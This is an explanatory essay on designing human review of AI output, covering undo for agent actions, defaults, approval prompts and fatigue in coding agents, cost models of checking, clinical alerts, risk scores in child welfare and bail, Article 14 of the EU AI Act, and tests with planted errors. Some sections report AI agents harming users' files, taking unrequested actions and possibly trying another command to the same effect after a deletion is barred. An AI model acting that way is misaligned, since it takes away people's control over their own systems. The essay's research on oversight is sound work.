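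Systems differ in how long they keep earlier versions. SAP's writing assistant has buttons for the previous and next versions and shows which prompt produced each one. On Apple's mobile devices, a user who goes back from version 3 to version 2 and enters a new prompt loses version 3, according to SAP's *AI Writing Assistant*. Oracle's *Enhancement to Writing Assistant with Email and Notes* describes versions that last only for the current editing session. Either limit would be awkward in an appeal, where someone may ask months later what the first draft contained.

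### Accepting part of a suggestion

A draft ruling is usually only partly right, so the referee may want to keep its account of the law and replace its finding about the faulty wiring. The *Inline-Action* pattern from Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) lets a user select part of an AI's output and edit it or write a new prompt about it, without having to change the rest.

Comparing the versions side by side helps the referee choose, provided the display shows deletions, such as a missing "not", as clearly as additions.

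Partial acceptance can also leave a document that contradicts itself. If the referee corrects the finding to state that the claimant did report the wiring, but keeps the conclusion that she lacked good cause, the ruling no longer makes sense. The software could store which conclusions depend on which findings, and prompt the referee to review a conclusion when a finding it depends on changes.

Many writing assistants offer a list of changes with one button to apply them all. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested alternatives to this design in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers had deliberately made four of them flawed, for example by citing invented studies.

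| How students responded to the list | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|
| Choice of accepting all, some or none | 32% |
| Separate decision on each suggestion | 31% |
| Separate decision with a written reason | 16% |

Splitting the list into eight decisions made almost no difference, so separate buttons alone did not make students judge each item separately. The students who accepted everything also decided faster. With separate decisions and no written reasons, they took a median of 53 seconds for all eight, compared with 121 seconds for the others.

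When accepting a suggestion is easy, some people accept far more wrong ones than others. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports an experiment in which experts could accept a pre-filled label with one click. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 58%. An office-wide average would hide a reviewer like this.

Offering more than one option may help. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a study by Oertel and colleagues in which programmers who were encouraged to look beyond the first suggestion adopted better code without becoming less productive. For a ruling, the interface might offer two versions of the disputed finding, one for each side's account.

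### Undo after an agent has acted

Restoring text is simple while the draft is only on the referee's screen. Undoing changes is harder when the AI is an agent, a system that can change records, send messages or make payments itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from changes the agent has made in the outside world, which software often cannot reverse. A user who returns a chat to an earlier message may therefore wrongly assume that the agent's outside actions have been undone too.

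Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person undoing the action already has the authority to put that state back.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The Nevada tool only drafts rulings. If the agency also let an AI agent act on them, the same "Undo" button would work differently for drafts and actions.

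| Agent's action | What undo can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a finding in the draft | Restore the old wording | Nothing, if nobody else has used the draft |
| Changes the amount on the claimant's record | Restore the old amount | Payments already sent at the wrong rate |
| Stops a payment | Pay the money later | Rent that the claimant missed in the meantime |
| Emails the ruling to both parties | Send a correction | Their knowledge of what it said |

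Restoring even a complete backup can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then worked on it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept that work when it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without restoring when the two edits overlapped. Similarly, undoing an agent's change to a benefit amount should not erase a new address that a clerk entered an hour later.

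People also disagree about which actions they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools that agents can use and sorted them into five classes, from read-only to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. Some of the disagreement was about whether a change still counts as reversible if people might have noticed it.

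*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that undo controls describe their consequences, not just name the command. For a referee, a button labelled "Withdraw the ruling and notify both parties" is much more informative than one labelled "Undo". The paper also argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Designers can't count on repair being available, because rollback was the rarest capability among the agents surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026).

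### What happens if the reviewer does nothing

A default is what happens when the reviewer takes no action. A code assistant usually shows its suggestion in grey text that disappears if the programmer keeps typing, so ignoring the suggestion rejects it. A date that the AI pre-fills in a form is accepted by default, because it stays unless someone changes it.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* takes its field evidence from the company ZoomInfo, where programmers accepted about a third of the suggestions from the code assistant GitHub Copilot. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers were more likely to accept a suggestion when their own past acceptance rate, or the project's, was higher. That could reflect habit, or some projects may suit the assistant better.

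Ready-made documents can act as powerful defaults. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI was supposed to help people send a cancellation letter. When it drafted the right letter, 88% sent a cancellation. For another 60 people, it drafted a suspension letter instead, and 45 sent it while only seven sent a cancellation. Participants reported their intentions only after the letters had gone, so some senders may have changed their minds and others may not have noticed the switch, but a log would have recorded both as acceptances.

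Defaults can do harm because people keep bad ones as well as good ones. In human data that *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used for comparison, people accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best option. A designer should therefore pre-fill a value only where the AI is reliable or a mistake is easy to fix, and should leave the field for the outcome of a ruling blank.

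### The right to modify a forecast

People can also reject AI advice too readily, and giving them some control over it can make them less likely to do so. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

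The size of the adjustment people could make hardly affected whether they chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. Participants made better forecasts when they could adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it and its forecasts were better than theirs.

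This result is encouraging for an organisation whose staff refuse to use a reliable model, but it is weaker support for override controls as a safeguard. People who could adjust a forecast by only 2 percentiles were almost as willing to use the model as those who could adjust it by 10, even though a 2-percentile change could never correct a forecast that was wrong by 30. A control that allows only small changes can therefore make people comfortable with a system without letting them fix its worst mistakes.

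More freedom isn't always better either. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues reported a task in which people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Letting them overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount raised use of the model from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not change the model's forecasts. Small adjustments worked better in that task. A referee's decision is different because it is either "approve" or "deny", so correcting a wrong denial requires a full override.

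### The cost of checking and overriding

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research could adjust a forecast by typing a number. A referee who overrides a draft ruling may have to write new reasons, and that effort can affect whether the referee looks for errors at all.

Let q be the chance that a suggestion is wrong and d the chance that a check reveals the error. Let c be the cost of checking, k the cost of overriding and L the cost to the reviewer of an error that gets through. Without a check, the expected cost is qL. With one, it is

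c + q[dk + (1 − d)L]

The reviewer always pays c, then pays k for errors the check reveals and L for those it misses. Subtracting this from qL shows that checking pays when

q·d·(L − k) > c

Suppose 5% of suggestions are wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the referee 20 minutes of later work.

| Situation | Checking is worth | Checking takes | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
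| Overriding is free | 48 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Overriding takes 9 minutes | 26 seconds | 30 seconds | No |
| Overriding takes 9 minutes, but a link speeds up the check | 26 seconds | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Overriding is free, but only 3% of suggestions are wrong | 29 seconds | 30 seconds | No |

A referee who counted only their own time would stop checking for errors if an override took more than 7.5 minutes, and the log would show few overrides because nobody was looking. If overriding took more than 20 minutes, the same referee would have a reason to sign a ruling they knew was wrong. Requiring a reason form or a supervisor's approval only for overrides makes overriding take longer.

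Based on the third row, making checking faster may help when overriding is unavoidably slow. The fourth row is less encouraging because checking brings less benefit as the AI improves, even with a perfect override button.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never override good suggestions. Suppose they wrongly override 2% of them, each override takes one minute, and each new error adds another 20 minutes. Checking then saves about 46 seconds by catching errors but loses 24 seconds by creating new ones. The net saving of 22 seconds is less than the 30 seconds that checking takes.

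Referees care about more than their own time, so these figures describe the pressure on them but don't predict what they will do. The figures also show where referees' interests differ from the public's. A wrong denial might take up 20 minutes of the referee's time and deprive the claimant of several weeks' income. If the claimant's loss were equivalent to 40 hours of work, a check in the free-override case would be worth about 96 minutes to the claimant and 48 seconds to the referee.

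Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two choices, accepting the AI's answer or solving the problem unaided. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one, a rational person accepts whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

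If solving takes two minutes and the reward and penalty together are worth 20, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time working alone should then accept any advice that is at least 75% likely to be right. So over-reliance can come from effort alone, even when people know exactly how good the AI is.

### Evidence on effort and rewards

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the effort needed to override an AI. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an AI's reading of a greenhouse gas figure. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one.

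Participants who had to type the figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% compared with 66%. In signal detection terms, the extra effort mostly made people more inclined to agree.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger incentives for accuracy improve checking. Beck and colleagues offered some participants £0.75 for finishing in the top 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), higher stakes made people more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. A bonus also can't give people knowledge they lack. When an error required understanding the reporting rules, participants handled it correctly only 31% of the time.

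Holstein and colleagues tried rewarding independent effort in an image-recognition task with 180 people. A bonus for solving any image unaided cut the share of AI answers that people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence, accuracy rose to 65.3% overall, and from 50% to 57% on images where people tended to do better than the AI.

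A target for the number of overrides would encourage the same gaming. Referees could meet it by changing harmless wording, and the record would then show a lot of human activity even though the rulings were no better.

### Adding friction to acceptance

If the effort of overriding a suggestion discourages users from checking it, a designer can remove that effort or make accepting take effort too. Tao and colleagues took the second approach by requiring students to write a reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

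| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted (H) | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted (F) | 65% | 41% |

The difference was statistically significant for flawed suggestions but not for sound ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, rises from about 0.5 to 1.3. Most designs in earlier sections changed how willing people were to agree with the AI, whereas this one helped them tell good suggestions from bad.

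Even with the improvement, students accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. They often accepted flawed suggestions with reasons such as "it's reasonable" and "worth adding", and some students gave "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. The extra effort was unusually worthwhile because half the suggestions were flawed.

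When errors are rare, people can start clicking through extra steps out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of these prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic ran a test, described by the developer Simon Willison, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, they saw one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command.

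Hyrax, a software website, reports that testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers may have had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, but the decline within a session would be expected if approving had become a habit.

The cost model gives another explanation. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, checking catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and each mistake wastes five hours, then checking saves an average of only about 14 seconds per command. A second "Are you sure?" box would add a click without changing any of those numbers.

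An approval step works better when the reviewer has to do part of the check. For example, the interface could require a referee to select the testimony that supports the decisive finding before signing a denial. This would show the referee when a finding lacks support, and any testimony selected would provide most of what a written reason needs. The step should apply to findings that decide the outcome and actions that nobody can fully undo, not to every date and spelling correction.

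Automatic screening can help keep such steps rare. Suppose software checks 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. A person would then see 1,088 commands, about 8% of them dangerous, and under the same assumptions as before, checking each would be worth about 20 minutes. The other 11 dangerous commands would run unchecked, so screening is safer for changes that can be reliably undone than for commands that delete data or send it to outsiders.

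## Overriding AI advice at work

Screening software can reduce the number of commands or drafts that reach a person, but that person still has to judge the rest under deadlines, with a supervisor and a share of the blame if something goes wrong. A Nevada referee with a well-designed "Reject" button could still sign a draft they doubt, because rewriting it would delay the next hearing. The model in the previous section treated the effort of checking and overriding as fixed, but an employer sets much of it.

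| Condition | Makes overriding easier | Makes overriding harder |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The referee can change the outcome alone | A manager often restores the AI's version |
| Time | The schedule allows for reading the record | The schedule assumes that every draft is sound |
| Required reasons | Accepting and overriding both need a reason | Only overriding needs one |
| Supervisor approval | The stakes decide which rulings need it | Only departures from the AI's advice need it |
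| Performance targets | They count errors found when experts re-decide a sample | They count only rulings per week |
| Blame | The agency stands behind a reasoned override | The referee alone answers for an override that goes wrong |

Employers tend to change several of these conditions at once, so field studies can rarely isolate one. The longest record comes from medicine.

### Clinical alerts

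When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that it interacts with another drug or could harm the patient's kidneys. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) notes that numerous studies have found that doctors often override these alerts.

Three studies also checked whether the alerts or the overrides were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interactions in primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers drugs that are risky for weak kidneys. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examines 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode.

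| Alerts | Share overridden | What researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, 2009–2011 | 60% of 24,849 | 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most | 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate |
| Kidney risks, over three years | 78.2% of 4,120 | 289 overrides by 35 clinicians | 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate |
| 20 medicines, 2019–2020 | Sample chosen to include both responses | 382 alerts | 7.3% of the alerts were clinically relevant |

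The first two override rates are fairly close, but most of the overrides were appropriate in one study and inappropriate in the other. If the 289 kidney overrides are typical, about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts ended in an inappropriate override. In the third study, dismissing every alert would have been right more than nine times in ten. The researchers picked those medicines because they expected the alerts to be less relevant, so the figure is weak evidence about alerts in general.

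A doctor's override rate was also a poor guide to their judgement. The 25 doctors who overrode the most kidney alerts dismissed 95.0% of them, compared with 78.9% for the others who overrode any, but the two groups' overrides were almost equally appropriate.

Most of the appropriate kidney overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function. The software had compared a single reading with a threshold, while the doctor could see that the reading was unusual. An alert that used recent readings would avoid some of these interruptions and give doctors fewer reasons to dismiss the rest. All three studies predate today's language models, but referees would likewise get into the habit of dismissing warnings from a modern tool that flags harmless citations.

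### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label. A worker who wanted to close such a call without an investigation needed a supervisor's approval.

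A software fault then caused database queries to sometimes return zeros in place of a family's real history, so the workers saw some incorrect scores. This created a test that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

| Calls | Sent for investigation |
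|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers closed 34% of the calls labelled mandatory, even though this required supervisor approval. They closed 43% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, so they had some ability to recognise mistaken labels, but the other 57% still led to an investigation.

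Workers were much better at noticing when a score underestimated risk. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated those with an underestimated score about twice as often as the others. Their suspicions were often correct, since after the investigation social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

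A "correct" score here is what the model would have produced from the right data, and it could still be wrong about the family. What the caller said may also have alerted the worker to the same danger that raised the correct score. The study therefore shows that workers did not blindly follow the displayed scores, but it can't show that they recognised when a score was faulty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' ability to hear the call and open the original records, where the family's history was intact. They also credit the workers' experience making these decisions before the county introduced the score. A Nevada referee who wrote rulings for years without the tool has a similar advantage, but one who joins after its introduction won't have it unless the agency provides practice writing rulings without the tool.

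Before the score was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the score mainly changed which families they chose.

### Kentucky judges and blame

In Kentucky, a recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it gave them no new information about the defendant. From March 2011, the state scored each arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new offence by adding up points. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. Judges saw only the risk category, which was low for scores of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

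In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so they could await trial at home without paying. Just before the law, 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had set no money bail in only 32% of them (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

Fear of blame is a plausible reason. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can tell when a judge has jailed someone who would have behaved well.

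Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges now received a recommendation for leniency for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although the scoring had not changed. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% across the low and moderate categories. Some of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

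Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges hardly needed an algorithm to recognise them as low-risk. Albright concludes that the recommendation protected judges by shifting some of the blame for any bad outcome to whoever had written it.

Even with that protection, judges overrode the recommendation more often than they followed it. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but all of them would have been released if judges had always followed the recommendation. This increase is smaller than Albright's because it counts everyone who left jail, including those who paid bail.

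Judges can differ greatly in how often they follow a tool's advice. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, and 22% followed more than 70%. Those who departed from the advice often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did.

Kentucky replaced this scoring system in 2013, but any recommendation could create the same incentive. In Nevada, a referee who signs the tool's denial can blame the tool if the ruling turns out to be wrong, while a referee who overrides the denial takes the blame alone. The agency could reduce this difference by judging rulings on the evidence available at the time, whether or not they matched the draft.

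### Approval prompts in coding agents

The most detailed recent evidence comes from programmers whose AI agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests usually lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. When asked how they handled approval requests, 47.7% said that they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may pay less attention than they say.

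How carefully participants checked a request depended on the type of request and the deadline. About three-quarters said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But one interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

A prompt can also omit what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; a few involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A better prompt would list the files the command would change.

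Programmers refuse more often when they can see what they are deciding. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, so not every rejection means the user caught an error. Still, the same people who approve nearly all permission requests do not simply agree to everything.

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Earlier research by Anthropic, reported in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the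 agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they can stop the agent before it does damage.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested letting people write rules for an AI agent in advance. The 113 participants had no software background, and each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

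The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with roughly 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for the automated reviewer. The rules themselves rarely let these actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and some may have been happy with the extra action.

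Salerno and colleagues recommend that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may be approving out of fatigue. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent barred from deleting a folder might try another command with the same effect. Similarly, a referee who rejects a finding because it rests on an unreliable note should be able to exclude the note, so that the next draft doesn't repeat the finding in new words.

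People who review finished AI-written code may also check it less than they should, given that AI wrote it. Salerno and colleagues cite an analysis in which proposed code changes with an AI co-author received fewer comments and reviews than changes written only by humans, and were accepted faster. This could be because the AI co-authored changes were simpler. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

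### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require a working override in many of these settings. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes tools for deciding on public benefits and some tools for courts and employers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. A provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

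- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9% of them. But two people looking at the same poor photograph will tend to make the same mistake.

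According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any automatic system logs that they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

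| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already in use on the relevant starting date are otherwise exempt until their design changes significantly. An EU benefits agency that introduced a tool like Nevada's in 2026 and left its design alone could wait until August 2030 to comply.

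Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do, which is easier to design for and inspect than what they actually do. A reject button that opens a nine-minute form would still let a reviewer override the AI, and a training slide might be enough to make the reviewer aware of automation bias. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26's requirement for authority and support could partly fill that gap if regulators interpret "support" to include enough time.

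### When overrides make decisions worse

Making overrides easy is a mistake if reviewers mostly use them to replace correct answers. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

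These results are for the AI and the physicians separately, so they do not show what a physician would do with the AI's diagnosis. They do show how careful the physician would have to be. Diagnosis has many possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one helps only if the replacement is right. The first section's condition for useful review therefore needs one more factor, s, the chance that the replacement is right. With p as the AI's accuracy, H as the hit rate and R as the correct rejection rate, review adds correct diagnoses only if

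(1 − p)·R·s > p·(1 − H)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the physician corrects a wrong AI diagnosis, and the right side is the share in which the physician replaces a correct one with a wrong one. Suppose the physician spots 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses and replaces them as accurately as physicians diagnosed the cases without AI.

| Cases | AI right (p) | Replacement right (s) | Right diagnoses the physician can reject before review does net harm |
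|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Typical emergency | 80% | 47% | 8.2% |

Even these limits are probably generous, because the cases that defeat the AI are likely to be harder than average for physicians too.

Evidence from real decisions supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice. A simple count of mistakes would make lenient judges look worse, because only people who leave jail can miss court or commit a new offence before trial. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they compared those 70 with the 70 the algorithm rated least risky.

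Some of those 70 would be people whom the judge had kept in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes using people whom lenient judges released but stricter ones would have detained.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than random choice.

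Judges who overrode the algorithm well and those who did so badly had similar experience, and they overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The good overriders were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the bad overriders put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The bad overriders also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

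Angelova and colleagues cite similar results. Managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, many did no better than random. Giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. But doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines did not fit.

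Adding a person to a strong automated check may also achieve very little. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, described in the previous section, the automatic classifier missed 116, and the human testers blocked only six of those. Blocking every command that either the person or the classifier flagged would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What average accuracy leaves out

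An accuracy score counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and makes 20 errors, of which 18 cause one unit of harm each and two cause 50 units each, for a total of 118. If reviewers correct both severe errors but introduce 30 ordinary ones, the number of errors rises from 20 to 48, while the total harm falls from 118 units to 48.

This argument supports human review only if reviewers catch the severe errors. In the example, they need to catch at least 30% of them to make up for the mistakes they add. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, review would raise the total harm to about 134 units. An organisation that defends overrides as protection against disasters therefore has to test how often its reviewers catch severe errors.

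Reviewers have a stronger case for overriding a system when they have information it lacks. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could hear the caller. In Kentucky, the 2011 scoring system added two points to the score of anyone without a verified local address of at least a year. The manager of a charity that posts bail told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients do return to court with the organisation's help, which the score would not show.

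An override form could ask for such information with a question like "What do you know that the draft does not take into account?" A referee who had read a letter missing from the AI's list of documents could answer easily, while one who only had a bad feeling about the claimant would struggle. The form should still allow overrides based on the evidence the AI had, because an AI can misread a document it has processed.

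Overrides can make decisions more or less fair. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. Albright found the same pattern among defendants with identical scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the score worsened racial disparities. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the best 10% of judges were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm. Organisations should therefore compare overrides across groups, among people with similar scores.

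Removing the override also has drawbacks. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. It cut the time they spent in jail by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in new arrests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a day in jail matters compared with a missed hearing. Accuracy figures can't settle that, and a model trained to predict missed hearings doesn't account for time in jail.

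The last argument for overrides is accountability, since people affected by a decision expect someone to answer for it. A signature provides accountability only if the signer could have decided otherwise. If the agency penalises overrides, the referee becomes responsible in name for a decision the tool made in practice. If the tool is more accurate than the referee, the agency could say so, take responsibility for the tool's decisions and reserve the referee's time for cases with new information or severe consequences.

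### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. For the Nevada referees, a test could work like this:

1. Experts take drafts from closed appeals and change one thing in each, such as the statute cited, a finding of fact or the list of documents used.
2. The software mixes these drafts with sound ones from other closed appeals.
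3. The referee reviews them all without knowing which are faulty.
4. The agency records whether the referee found the specific error, and how many sound drafts the referee accepted.
5. The referee sees the results and the evidence that would have exposed each error.

The sound drafts are essential, because a referee who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch a share R of the planted errors, and they correctly overturned C real errors in the same period, then

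real errors missed ≈ C·(1 − R) / R

If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and overturn 30 real ones, they have missed about 20 real errors. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, they have missed 70.

That assumption is the main weakness of the method. Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command, which should be easier to notice than a subtle one, but its testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. These differences push the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which matters more. Designers can also plant only the errors they have thought of. A county that tested its hotline workers in 2016 might have planted scores that were too high or too low, but it probably would not have thought to simulate a database that replaced a family's history with zeros.

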